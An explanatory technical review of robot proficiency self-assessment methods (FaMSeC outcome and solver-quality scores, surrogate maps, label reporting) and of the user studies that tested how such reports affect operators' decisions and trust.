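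With more classes, the weights can move the score far from 2p − 1. The 30% success rate with a score of 0.36 is a mild case. A high success rate can also produce a negative score. If 90% of runs only just meet the threshold and 10% miss it by 20 classes, the score is (0.9 − 2.0)/(0.9 + 2.0) = −0.38. When each percentage point of battery is its own class and the threshold is 40%, a success can have a weight from 1 to 61 and a failure can have a weight from 1 to 40. A drone that succeeds in half of its runs could then score as low as −0.95 or as high as 0.97.

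Whether this is a fault depends on what the operator values. Counting margins makes sense if each extra site surveyed is worth about the same. But if the threshold is a hard limit, such as the charge needed to fly home, the success rate is the better summary, because surplus charge on one flight doesn't make up for running out of power on another.

The number of classes also affects the score. Suppose that 60% of runs end with 35% battery, the other 40% of runs end with 70% battery, and the operator requires 40% battery.

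| Classes | Weight of a failure | Weight of a success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point each | 5 | 31 | 0.61 |
| Ten points each (30–39%, 40–49% and so on) | 1 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Two classes (below 40%, 40% or more) | 1 | 1 | −0.20 |

Every row has the same drone, rollouts and threshold, and the same 40% of runs succeed. Only the analyst's choice of classes differs, and it changes the score from negative to clearly positive. A GOA score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also lists the classes. Keating and Shadwick's ratio does not have this problem, since it stays the same when the units change from percentages to fractions of a charge.

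At the ends of the scale, the score no longer depends on the margins. If no rollout fails, DLPM is 0 and the score is 1, whether every run ended at 41% battery or at 95%. Israelsen and colleagues describe a score of 1 as certainty that the robot will vastly exceed the standard, but it means only that no rollout fell short. This weakens the argument from safety margins, because a design engineer would care a great deal about the difference between 41% and 95%. If the simulator overestimates the remaining battery by two points, every run that ended at 41% would be a failure in reality. Counting the rollouts that still succeed at a threshold of 45% or 50% would reveal this risk.

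Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that different distributions can produce the same score. A moderately positive score may come from many small gains and a rare large loss, or from many small losses and a rare large gain. They suggest using an α of 2 or more, setting separate thresholds for gains and losses, or plotting the score over a range of thresholds.

A higher α helps when a common small gain balances a rare large loss. If 90% of runs gain 1 and 10% lose 9, the score is 0 with α = 1 and −0.80 with α = 2. A higher α does not help with another of their test cases, which has symmetrical outcomes. An even chance of −1 or +1 scores 0 for any α, and so does an even chance of −10 or +10, because multiplying all the margins by ten cancels out in the ratio. Separate thresholds distinguish the two. If the operator tolerates losses of up to 5, the robot with outcomes of ±1 scores 1 and the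 other scores 0.33.

### Reporting a probability and an interval instead

The simplest alternative is to report the success rate. Acharya and colleagues give the example of an aircraft with "80% confidence in reaching the target location within 10 minutes". This confidence is an ordinary probability, estimated from the share of simulated runs that arrive in time. An operator can check it over many missions, since about eight in ten should succeed, whereas checking a GOA score of 0.6 this way requires knowing the whole outcome distribution.

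A probability also comes with standard methods for expressing sampling error. In the invented example, 13 of 25 rollouts reach three targets, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate runs from 31% to 72%. The GOA score has sampling error as well, though a bare score of 0 does not show it. A rough standard error is easy to calculate. Give each successful rollout its weight as a positive number v and each failed one its weight as a negative number, and let s be the score. Then:

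standard error ≈ √(Σ (v − s|v|)²) / Σ |v|

For three targets, the standard error is √48 / 32 = 0.22, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.42 to 0.42. From 25 rollouts, the operator cannot tell whether the true score is clearly bad or clearly good. The approximation is poor near −1 and 1. When every run succeeds, it gives a standard error of 0, and a bound on the failure rate is more informative.

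Published scores also do not all use the same scale. In the 2023 delivery experiment, Conlon and colleagues reported GOA as a number between 0 and 1. The obvious conversion, (score + 1)/2, turns a neutral 0 into 0.5 and makes every score look like a probability, though it is one only for yes-or-no outcomes.

The printed formula for an older score based on rewards is probably a misprint. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) simulated a ground robot 100 times on each of several obstacle maps, with a fixed threshold of zero total reward. Their printed formula is 2/(1 + e^(UPM/LPM)) − 1. It has no logarithm, and its partial moments average the rewards themselves instead of their distances from the threshold. With a threshold of zero, it cannot produce a negative score, yet they label scores down to −1. Anyone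 reimplementing the method should use the formula with the logarithm.

### The 2025 aircraft study

The fullest published application of GOA is the drone survey by Conlon and colleagues. They simulated a fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of 2.6 m and a mass of 2.6 kg in Gazebo, an open-source robot simulator. The battery drained in proportion to thrust, and the wind had the same speed and direction everywhere.

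Conlon and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to predict the drone's flight, using 40,000 recorded one-minute flights with random actions. At each one-second step, the network took in the drone's action and 18 numbers describing the aircraft's position and motion, the wind, the battery level, the air temperature and the payload. During training, it predicted the next ten steps. In flight, the drone used the same kind of planner as the simulated arm Pusher, with this network making the predictions, and replanned every second.

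Conlon and colleagues' diagram of the method shows rollouts drawn from a learned world model, but they write that the experiment's rollouts came from Gazebo. In that setup, the network only chose the actions. The rollouts could therefore show its mistakes as bad flying, as a real flight would, but could not expose errors in Gazebo's physics.

Six targets lay around the mission area, at heights of 100 or 150 m. Conlon and colleagues ran 25 rollouts of the 60-second mission in calm air and 25 in the steady wind of about 7 m/s. In calm air, the drone flew fairly straight paths, turning left or right at the start to visit the three targets on that side. In the wind, it wandered with no obvious strategy.

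They calculated scores for three outcomes at every possible threshold, and picked out four questions that an operator might ask:

| Question | Calm: mean (standard deviation) | Calm: score | Wind: mean (standard deviation) | Wind: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40% battery at the end? | 52% (23) | above 0.5 | 27% (23) | below −0.5 |
| First target within 20 seconds? | 17 s (4) | above 0.5 | 16 s (8) | above 0.5 |
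| At least three targets? | 3 (0) | 1.0 | 2.5 (1) | between −0.2 and 0.2 |
| At least four targets? | 3 (0) | −1.0 | 2.5 (1) | below −0.5 |

The scores depend on the spread of outcomes as well as the average. The mean number of targets reached fell only from 3 to 2.5 in the wind, but individual runs reached between zero and four. The score for three targets therefore dropped from 1.0 to around 0. For four targets, the drone in the wind scored slightly higher than the one in calm air, which never reached a fourth. Keating and Shadwick found the same reversal with their two investments.

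For the battery, both scores were above 0.5 when the operator required only 10%, and both were below −0.5 at 70% or more. At every threshold in between, the drone in calm air scored higher.

Conlon and colleagues interpret a score above 0.5 as high certainty of success, but the battery figures do not support this. If battery levels in calm air roughly follow a bell curve, a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 23 points give a score of about 0.58 for the 40% threshold, but only a 70% chance of meeting it. In the wind, the same calculation gives a score of about −0.61 and a 29% chance of success. An operator who took the first score to mean near-certain success and the second to mean near-certain failure would be wrong on about three missions in ten in either condition.

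The timing scores also need some caution. Conlon and colleagues report a score of 1.0 in both winds for any limit longer than 20 seconds. The formula gives exactly 1 only if every run meets the limit, but they also report that in the wind the drone sometimes reached its first target only in the last few seconds of the mission.

The procedure ran on a laptop with a four-core processor and a graphics card. Simulating a set of rollouts took 46.7 seconds on average, and analysing the set took 0.5 milliseconds. If simulation time scales linearly with the number of rollouts, 300 rollouts would take a little over nine minutes, which is still practical before a planned launch.

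Conlon and colleagues give standard deviations for the outcomes and the computing times but report no sampling error for the scores. The omission matters most for the question about three targets in the wind. The 25 rollouts for that question have nearly the same mean and spread as the invented example, whose score is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction.

Conlon and colleagues flew no real aircraft in the study and did not compare the scores with a second set of simulated flights. The experiment shows that GOA scores fall when wind makes the simulated mission harder, but not how often a drone with a given score would succeed in the air. The researchers propose tests on live aircraft, with human operators, as future work.

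## Covering many conditions and finding the cause of a low score

An operator who sees a low score will want to know the cause and whether the robot could do the job under other conditions. Even with the best policy for each of the three road networks, the delivery truck's score ranged from the minimum possible, where the truck could not avoid capture, to clearly positive, where it had several escape routes.

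### The same bad score on an easy network

Israelsen and colleagues then went back to the easiest network and tested a policy that the planner had not finished computing. Every total reward was below zero, and the score was −1.

This forecast is correct for the truck as it stands, and the dispatcher should cancel the run on either network. But on the hopeless network the dispatcher needs another road or destination, while on the easy one the truck only needs more time to plan. The outcome score cannot distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the threshold and the outcome distribution, and every rollout falls short in both.

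FaMSeC therefore has a separate factor for solver quality. Israelsen and colleagues compare this factor to an athlete's ability, as opposed to the state of the game, because a strong athlete may know that the game is already lost.

### Comparing the planner with a slower one

1. Choose a reference. This "trusted solver" is a planner that uses more time, memory or processing power than the robot has. It need not find the best policy, but it should do reasonably well on all tasks of the same kind.
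2. Simulate the mission many times with the robot's own planner, and calculate the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the total rewards.
3. Find the same two numbers, μ_t and σ_t, for the reference.
4. Calculate the Hellinger distance H between the two reward distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two bell curves:

   H² = 1 − √(2σ_cσ_t / (σ_c² + σ_t²)) · exp(−(μ_c − μ_t)² / (4(σ_c² + σ_t²)))

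5. Add a sign and a scale. H is the same whether the robot's planner is better or worse than the reference, and it can be close to 1 when two narrow distributions are a trivial distance apart. The adjusted distance is

   M = ± H · √(|μ_c − μ_t| / (r_H − r_L))

   with a plus if the robot's planner has the higher mean. Here r_H and r_L are the highest and lowest rewards seen across many tasks.
6. Convert M to a scale from 0 to 2 with 2 / (1 + e^(−5M)). A value of 1 means that the planners are equally good, and a value near 0 means that the robot's planner is much worse.

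(The 2025 paper prints M/5 in the exponent and reverses the sign of the difference in means. The version here fits the paper's own example values.)

Suppose the reference averages a reward of 500 and the robot's planner averages 200, both with a standard deviation of 300. If rewards across many tasks span 4,000 points, the solver quality is 0.77. If they span only 400, the same 300-point gap matters more, and the solver quality is 0.37.

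Israelsen and colleagues compare total rewards because simulation can produce them for any policy. Comparing how two planners rate each position of the truck and the gang would not always work, because a tree search examines only some positions.

If the two means are equal, M is 0 and the solver quality is exactly 1, however much the spreads differ. A planner that always earns a middling reward would therefore count as equal to one with the same mean whose truck sometimes delivers and is sometimes captured. Israelsen and colleagues also acknowledge that bell curves fit the truck's rewards only roughly, because the rewards fall into two clusters.

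### Predicting the reference's results

A robot that needs a faster planner cannot run the slow reference before every mission. Engineers can instead run the reference in advance on many sample tasks and train a surrogate, a quick model that predicts a simulation's results from a few features of the task. The idea comes from research on predicting how long an algorithm will take to solve a given problem.

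For the truck, Israelsen and colleagues generated 500 random road networks with 8 to 35 intersections and kept 341, leaving out those that were too dense to read easily or where the truck started right next to its destination or the gang. They trained two small neural networks to predict the mean and the spread of the reference's rewards from the number of intersections and the chance that the truck goes the way it steers.

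With only these inputs, the surrogate predicts an average over easy and hard networks of the same size. On a map where capture is unavoidable, the truck's planner would fall far short of that average and get a low solver quality, even though the reference would have failed too. The low score would then indicate a poor planner when the roads caused the failure, which is the confusion the factor was meant to prevent. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that other features, such as the starting positions, are probably relevant. If there is time before launch, running the reference on the actual map avoids the problem.

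### Four experiments with planning depth

The truck's planner is a tree search whose depth is the number of moves it looks ahead. Israelsen and colleagues varied the depth and other settings in four experiments. They simulated the reference directly in the first two and used a surrogate in the last two.

| Intersections | What varied | Reference depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Depth, from 1 to 10 | 9 | Depths 6 to 10 about equal to the reference, depths 1 to 3 much worse |
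| 45 | Depth, from 1 to 28 in steps of 3 | 25 | Only depths 22 and 28 similar to the reference |
| 13 | Chance that the truck goes the way it steers | 8 | At 25%, depth 3 slightly better and depth 1 moderately worse; at 75%, depth 3 slightly worse and depth 1 much worse |
| 13 | The same chance, and how readily the search tries unpromising moves | 8 | Depth 3 slightly worse at both points examined; depth 1 slightly better at one and moderately worse at the other |

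A depth of 9 was ample on the small network, but depths of 7 and 10 did very badly on the large one, even with ten times as many search simulations per decision. Some other planner settings also differed between the two experiments, so size may not be the only reason. Still, a planner tuned on a small map needs a new check on a larger one.

Looking further ahead did not always help. On the large network, depth 1 had a solver quality of 0.83 and did better than depths 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that planners with moderate depth predicted enough danger to wait, and lost points for every step they waited. An analyst who tested a planner by raising its depth from 7 to 10 would have found it still far below the reference, and might have wrongly blamed the roads for the low score.

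A plot of both scores for the 341 networks shows the result of one simulated delivery on each. Successes were more common where both scores were high, although a few deliveries succeeded with both scores low.

### From single missions to a map of conditions

A surrogate can also predict the mission outcome itself. The analyst simulates the drone at a selection of wind speeds and payloads, fits a surrogate to the results, and uses it to estimate the outcome at the combinations in between. Together, the estimates map the conditions in which the drone is competent.

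Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, made such a map for a simulated robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. Eight conditions varied, including the object's mass and friction. A fitted formula gives the friction coefficient at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of m kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

Heavier objects need a surface with more grip. The minimum friction coefficient is 0.56 for a half-kilogram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. An operator can use these thresholds more easily than a single success rate, but the underlying model is only moderately accurate. Given one failed run and one successful run, it assigns the higher risk to the failed one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

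Kim also recorded how each run failed, which helps to find the cause. The arm with a two-fingered gripper sometimes dropped objects, ran out of time or hit something. A second arm, with a suction gripper, failed only by missing grasps.

Another common surrogate, the Gaussian process, provides an uncertainty with every prediction. It assumes that similar conditions lead to similar outcomes. With a single simulated wind speed x₀, the similarity of another wind speed x is

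ρ = exp(−(x − x₀)² / ℓ²)

where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the similarity fades. Suppose the analyst starts by assuming that the drone ends with 40% battery, give or take 20 points, and sets ℓ to 4 m/s. A large batch of rollouts at 4 m/s then gives an average of 52%. The prediction elsewhere is 40 + 12ρ, and its standard deviation is 20√(1 − ρ²):

| Wind | Predicted battery | Standard deviation |
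|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 52% | 0 points |
| 5 m/s | 51% | 7 points |
| 8 m/s | 44% | 19 points |
| 12 m/s | 40% | 20 points |

The 40% in the last row, for 12 m/s, is just the starting assumption. An operator who saw the predictions without the standard deviations could mistake it for a simulation result.

With more simulated conditions, the computer combines them by solving a set of linear equations. It can also learn a separate length scale for each condition, giving a long one to a condition that has little effect, perhaps air temperature. The smoothness assumption remains a risk. If the drone suddenly cannot make headway in winds above 6 m/s, a map based on simulations at 4 and 8 m/s will show a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop.

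### Choosing the next condition to simulate

The standard deviations also show where another batch of rollouts would be most informative. In the example, a batch at 12 m/s would add much more information than one at 5 m/s. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes the general procedure: fit the surrogate to a few initial simulations, rate every candidate condition with an "acquisition function", simulate the highest-rated one, and repeat.

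In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with a real robot arm. They ran 2,331 trials over three tasks, varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint, and used the results to compare ways of choosing 100 trials. Choosing by uncertainty typically saved 20 to 40 of the 100 compared with choosing at random. The selection works the same way in simulation, where it is most useful if each run is slow or many conditions vary.

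Uncertainty alone is not always the best basis for choosing which conditions to simulate. If the operator requires the drone to finish with 40% battery, it matters little whether it would finish with 5% or 15% in a gale, because it fails either way. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) discusses methods that concentrate on the boundary between success and failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) combines three aims: reducing uncertainty, refining the boundary and finding likely failures. It also accounts for how often each condition occurs in operation, so it focuses less on winds the drone will rarely meet.

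Kim used a simpler method, running 10,000 simulations of the first arm spread evenly over the conditions, then another 10,000 in conditions where the success rate had been between 30% and 70%. Each batch took about four and a half hours on one graphics card. The arm succeeded in 33.3% of the first batch, 63.9% of the second and 48.6% of the two combined. These figures don't predict the success rate in a particular factory, because Kim chose the conditions to locate the boundary rather than to match any factory's mix of objects. To predict that rate, the analyst can average the map's predictions over the conditions expected in the factory, then check the result with new rollouts drawn from those conditions.

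### Reusing earlier rollouts

Each rollout used to build a map contributes to predictions for nearby conditions. Stored rollouts are also useful when only the weather forecast changes. Suppose the drone keeps enough battery in 95% of calm rollouts and 10% of windy ones. If the forecast changes to a 60% chance of wind, the analyst can calculate that the drone has a 44% chance of keeping enough battery, without running new simulations. When conditions vary continuously, the analyst can reweight the stored rollouts as in importance sampling.

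Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2022 master's thesis in which Jamison McGinley uses approximate Bayesian computation to reuse and add to earlier outcome assessments. In general, this technique keeps the stored simulations that resemble later observations.

Reweighting cannot make up for missing conditions. If no stored rollout has a wind of 12 m/s, no set of weights will show how the robot performs in that wind. Rollouts also become outdated when engineers change the policy or the world model.

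### Outside the simulated range

Kim's formula shows how a surrogate can fail outside the simulated conditions. The simulations covered objects of up to 2 kg and friction coefficients of up to 1.2. Above about 1.4 kg, the formula requires more friction than any simulation included. For a 3 kg object, it gives a friction coefficient of −5.4, which is physically impossible. That error is obvious, but a surrogate can just as easily produce a wrong number that looks plausible.

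The truck's surrogate learned from networks with up to 35 intersections. The network with 45 is outside that range, but an ordinary neural network would return a prediction for it without any warning. The surrogate also predicts a spread, but this describes how much the reference's rewards vary from run to run, not how far off its prediction might be. Israelsen and colleagues recommended in 2018 that the surrogate also report the uncertainty of its own predictions, and in 2025 they suggested Gaussian processes or Bayesian neural networks for unfamiliar conditions.

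The analyst needs to check combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately. If the analyst simulated heavy payloads only in calm air and strong winds only with light payloads, a heavy payload in strong wind is outside the simulated range, although both values appear in the data. A condition that never varied is also easy to overlook. If every rollout assumed 20 °C, the map applies only at that temperature, even though temperature does not appear on it.

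Changing the simulator can also invalidate a map. Kim trained a robot model that succeeded in 97.65% of runs on a benchmark in one simulator and in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another. Kim attributes the gap to the simulators, but the tasks appear to have changed too, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The safest map entry for a combination of conditions that nobody simulated is "not assessed".

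## Reporting the result to the operator and what user studies found

In the aircraft study, each of the 25 simulated missions produced a battery level, an arrival time, a target count and a flight path. An operator about to launch the drone has no time to study all of this, so the software must summarize it. Conlon and colleagues propose five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". Labels are quick to read, but the same simulations can support other kinds of report that suit different decisions.

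### Four forms of report

A verbal label works well when the operator is choosing between a few fixed options, such as letting a ground robot drive itself or steering it by hand. In their 2022 navigation study, Conlon and colleagues showed participants a sentence above the map, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." The wording is less clear at the bottom of the scale. An operator could easily take "very bad confidence" to mean that the forecast is uncertain, but in the aircraft study it means a high certainty of failure.

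A probability with a range suits an operator who has to weigh a gain against a loss. If a completed mission gains B and a failed one loses C, compared with staying on the ground, then flying is worthwhile on average when the chance of success is above C / (B + C). If the loss of the drone is four times the value of the survey, the operator needs a chance of success above 80%. In the invented example where 13 of 25 rollouts reach three targets, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 31% to 72%. An operator who needs 80% can therefore cancel the flight, but one who needs 50% cannot decide from this result and should ask for more rollouts, because 50% falls inside the interval.

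Reporting both a typical case and a bad case helps the operator prepare, for example by deciding how many spare batteries to pack. If battery levels in the aircraft study roughly follow a bell curve, the drone typically ends a calm mission with 52% charge, but one calm mission in ten ends with less than 23%. In wind, the typical level is 27% and the bad case is an empty battery. The bad case is harder to estimate than the typical one because only two or three of 25 runs are in the worst tenth.

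Sample trajectories show where the robot would go, which a score does not. In calm air, the simulated drone turned either left or right at the start, so an operator who saw the paths would know to keep both sides clear of other aircraft. However, a few samples can miss a failure. If the drone fails in 10% of missions, five randomly chosen trajectories include no failure 59% of the time. The analyst can avoid this by choosing one trajectory of each kind and stating how common that kind is. Mission teams also simulate autonomous software. Operators of NASA's Perseverance rover, for example, simulate its onboard planner before sending a plan to Mars, because the planner can reschedule activities by itself.

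A short report can combine several of these forms. For the invented example, it might read: "The drone reached at least three targets in 13 of 25 simulated missions (52%, with a 95% interval of 31–72%). It reached three targets in the median mission and none in the worst."

Operators may also want to change the question after seeing the answer. In an example from Conlon and colleagues, a supervisor asks whether the drone will visit four or more targets, sees "very bad" for both wind conditions, and then has to ask about three. A small table of results at several thresholds would have answered both questions at once.

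When a report covers several FaMSeC factors, Israelsen and colleagues suggest either listing them all or reporting only the worst one. Reporting only the worst requires a common scale, which the factors don't have. Outcome scores run from −1 to 1, and solver quality runs from 0 to 2. An outcome score of 0.9 is excellent, while a solver quality of 0.95 means that the planner is slightly worse than its reference. A program that picked the lowest number would report the outcome score, even though solver quality is the weaker result.

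### What "very good" means on three scales

The studies use the same five labels but assign them to different score ranges. On a scale from −1 to 1, "very good" starts at 0.75 in the navigation study and at 0.5 in the aircraft study. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), which used a ground robot, starts it at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, a success rate of p gives a score of 2p − 1 on the −1 to 1 scale and p on the 0 to 1 scale, so the labels are easy to convert into success rates.

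| Label | Navigation study (2022) | Aircraft study (2025) | Ground robot study (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 87.5% or more | above 75% | 75% or more |
| Good | 62.5–87.5% | 60–75% | 60–75% |
| Fair | 37.5–62.5% | 45–60% | 40–60% |
| Bad | 12.5–37.5% | 25–45% | 25–40% |
| Very bad | below 12.5% | 25% or less | below 25% |

A robot that succeeds in 80% of its rollouts is "good" on the navigation scale and "very good" on the other two. The aircraft scale is also inconsistent near its middle. Its "bad" range extends up to −0.1, but in the example with the supervisor every score between −0.2 and 0.2 counts as an even chance, so a score of −0.15 is both "bad" and an even chance.

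The last column assumes that the ground robot's scores use the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, as GOA normally does. Conlon and colleagues print the formula with the ratio itself. With that formula, a goal that the robot misses in 70% of rollouts has a ratio of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and a score of 1/(1 + e^(−0.43)) = 0.61, which is "good". "Very good" would start at a success rate of 52%. A robot that never succeeded would score 0.5, which is "fair", so a program that used the printed formula would never report anything lower. The formula is probably a misprint, since they describe the ratio as ranging from negative to positive infinity, which is true only of its logarithm.

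Even the correct formula can label a likely failure "good" when the outcome has more than two classes. Suppose the operator needs the drone to reach two of six targets. In 70% of rollouts it reaches one, and in 30% it reaches all six. The successes exceed the requirement by so much that they raise the score to 0.36, or 0.68 on the 0 to 1 scale. All three scales label this "good", although the drone will probably fail. An operator deciding whether to launch would almost certainly misread that label.

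Labels also hide sampling error. In the example with 13 successes in 25 rollouts, the operator would see "fair", but the 95% interval for the score extends from "bad" to "good" on both the navigation and aircraft scales.

In their 2023 delivery experiment, Conlon and colleagues mention different labels, ranging from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". These suit GOA less well than "good" and "bad" because they describe a probability, which GOA is not. People also disagree about what such words mean. In 1951, US intelligence analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The UN's climate panel tries to prevent such misunderstandings by publishing a table in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. A robot's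 report can prevent them more directly by printing the success rate next to the label.

### A correct assessment and a correctly understood one

A report can fail because the forecast is wrong or because the operator misunderstands it. Norton, Admoni and colleagues, in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, propose separate measures for these problems. They divide the exchange into four stages:

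1. The robot's software assesses how well the robot can do the task.
2. The software communicates the assessment.
3. The person interprets it.
4. The software infers the person's intentions and understanding from what they do next, and may then revise the assessment or explain it differently.

The measures for assessment include how well the stated uncertainty matches performance and how close predicted completion times are to actual ones. Those for communication include the amount of clutter and the time needed to deliver the message. For understanding, Norton and colleagues borrow three levels from research on situation awareness: whether the person notices the information, grasps its meaning, and can predict what will happen.

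The drone that reaches one target in 70% of rollouts shows why the stages need separate tests. The assessment may be perfectly accurate, with the real drone also failing 70% of the time, but the label would lead most operators to expect success. Asking operators how many of the next ten missions they expect to succeed would reveal the misunderstanding, since the right answer is about three.

In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich concentrate on the first stage. They train a second model to correct a robot's assessments of itself, and test it on a simulated navigation task and a task with a real type of industrial arm, the Sawyer. They measure calibration, which means, for example, that about 80% of the missions with a forecast of 80% succeed, and discriminability, which means that successful missions tend to have higher forecasts than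 failed ones. A program that forecasts 80% for every mission is perfectly calibrated if 80% of them succeed, but it doesn't help the operator choose between missions. The second model matched existing methods on calibration, and it had very high discriminability even when the original assessment discriminated much less well.

An assessment can be accurate even when it predicts that a robot will usually fail. Israelsen and colleagues recommend checking accuracy with the Brier score, for which lower is better. If a truck succeeds in 10% of its deliveries and the forecast is 10% each time, the score is 0.09. If another truck succeeds in 90% of its deliveries and the forecast is 50% each time, the score is 0.25, which is worse. The dispatcher should prefer the second truck but has more reason to believe the forecasts for the first.

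### Two online experiments

Researchers have tested FaMSeC reports mainly with members of the public in online simulations. In Brett Israelsen's 2019 experiment, 255 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, acted as dispatchers for the delivery truck. Each saw 40 randomly assigned maps with different starting points and destinations. Some saw a report on the expected outcome, some a report on solver quality, some both and some neither. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, lost a little for cancelling a run and lost much more if the gang caught the truck.

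In the navigation study, 155 participants from the same marketplace guided a simulated robot across a grid of about 30 by 7 squares. Craters ended the mission, and hidden debris could throw the robot off course. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored. Participants could drive the robot themselves or let it drive itself, switching between the two at any time, and they could also abort the mission.

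Conlon and colleagues varied both the reports and the robot. Every participant did some tasks without a report. In the other tasks, some saw labels calculated from 100 simulated runs of the mission, and the rest saw random labels. Some participants had a robot that followed the best available policy, while others had one that followed it only half the time and otherwise moved at random. No participant knew which kind of report or robot they had.

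The calculated reports may have overrated the erratic robot. Conlon and colleagues describe running the 100 simulations with the good policy, and they may have done this for both robots. The truck and the grid robot existed only in simulation, so neither experiment included a sim-to-real gap.

In the navigation study, Conlon and colleagues also set the threshold themselves, at a total reward of zero. Before participants started, the researchers taught them the definition of each label and gave them a quiz. The experiment therefore tested how people use a report based on someone else's standard, after some training in how to read it.

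### Effects on decisions and performance

Truck dispatchers who saw reports made better decisions. Israelsen and Ahmed describe a strong positive effect on participants' total scores when they saw either report or both, but do not give its size. The reports had a negligible effect on decision time. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the group that saw both reports did significantly better than the other groups and completed more deliveries on average. Participants could only approve or cancel runs, so the improvement must have come from choosing the right runs. Because the group completed more deliveries, it also can't have raised its score simply by cancelling more often.

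The effect on performance is less clear in the navigation study. Teams failed significantly less often with calculated reports than without any. Conlon and colleagues report an effect size of 0.22, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. However, their published test statistic of 19.8 for 904 runs gives a smaller effect, √(19.8/904) ≈ 0.15. Both values are below the 0.35 they report for having the good robot instead of the erratic one.

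Two features of the experiment make the reported benefit less certain. Participants aborted more missions when they saw a report, which may account for part of the drop in failures. Aborting is useful if the robot is expensive, but it does not get more robots to the goal. The statistical test also treats all runs as independent, although each participant contributed about eight. One unusually careful person could therefore affect several results, so the test probably understates the uncertainty.

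Conlon and colleagues measured decisions separately from performance, using the share of moves that the participant left to the robot:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

A value of 1 means the robot drove all the way, and −1 means the participant did. Participants took over significantly more often when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". They still let the robot drive some of the time after a poor report, which may reflect a general preference for automatic driving.

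But participants tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate. This makes deploying such reports risky, because an operator may have no way to tell when a report is wrong. The navigation study does not establish how much damage wrong reports do, because Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their test of mission outcomes.

The payment rules in this experiment also show how a label can leave out information needed for a decision. Each participant started a task with 5 points, lost all of them if the robot fell into a crater, lost 3 for aborting and lost 0.1 for each move made by hand. Letting the robot drive all the way therefore earned an average of 5p points, where p is the chance of success, while aborting immediately left 2. Letting it drive was better whenever p was above 40%.

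The label's usefulness for this choice depends on how the rewards map to success rates. The robot gained 100 for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost 1 per move. Suppose a successful run takes 30 moves and a failed one ends after 10. The total rewards are then +70 and −110, and with GOA's usual logarithmic formula the label "bad" covers success rates from 18% to 49%. A participant who saw "bad" should have aborted if the success rate was 30% but let the robot drive if it was 45%. A printed percentage would have been enough to choose correctly, at least for someone who did not plan to take the controls.

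### Effects on trust

The reports had less effect on trust than on decisions. In the truck experiment, participants who saw both reports said they trusted the planning software slightly more than the other groups did. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small increase as a good sign, because the deliveries were difficult and often failed. A large increase would have suggested that the mere presence of the reports made people trust the truck.

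This interpretation is reasonable, but average trust is a weak test of it. A useful report should raise trust before missions the robot will complete and lower it before missions it will fail. These changes could cancel out, leaving the average unchanged. Comparing trust before missions that succeeded with trust before missions that failed would show whether the reports had worked.

Calculated reports did not significantly increase trust in the navigation study. Participants rated the robot's capability and reliability on a standard questionnaire after each group of four tasks. Conlon and colleagues used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to detect an increase, but the p-values were still 0.06 for capability and 0.25 for reliability. Their test statistics imply differences of around a tenth of a standard deviation or less. Participants with the good robot rated it 1.13 standard deviations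 higher on capability and 1.0 higher on reliability than those with the erratic one, so people seem to have based their trust mostly on watching the robot drive.

Conlon and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire was part of the problem, because participants may have rated how well the robot drove and ignored how well its software predicted the robot's performance. Someone can reasonably distrust a robot's driving while trusting its forecast of failure, and a single trust rating cannot separate the two. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'*, do report increased trust, better performance and better-informed choices about when to let the robot drive in an online navigation experiment.

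### From online participants to trained operators

The Mechanical Turk participants did not need experience with robots. Their position resembles that of an operator who has just received an unfamiliar machine, but not that of a pilot with hundreds of flights. An experienced operator already has a sense of what the robot can do, so they might gain less from a report and might also notice a wrong one sooner. Norton and colleagues expect the best way to communicate an assessment to depend on the person's experience.

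Evidence with physical robots is more limited than the literature suggests. Israelsen and colleagues cite the 2024 ground robot study by Conlon and colleagues as a study with human participants and a physical robot that had similar findings. Conlon and colleagues describe the part involving people as a small, qualitative demonstration, in which a supervisor received labels that the software updated during the mission. Their main experiments tested the assessment method in simulation and on a live robot.

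The right format for aircraft is still an open question. The 2025 study says it is not obvious how to present such information to people who supervise much faster vehicles. An experiment could give trained drone operators the same rollouts as a label, a percentage with a range or a set of flight paths, and compare which missions they choose to fly.

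## How closely simulated outcomes match real ones

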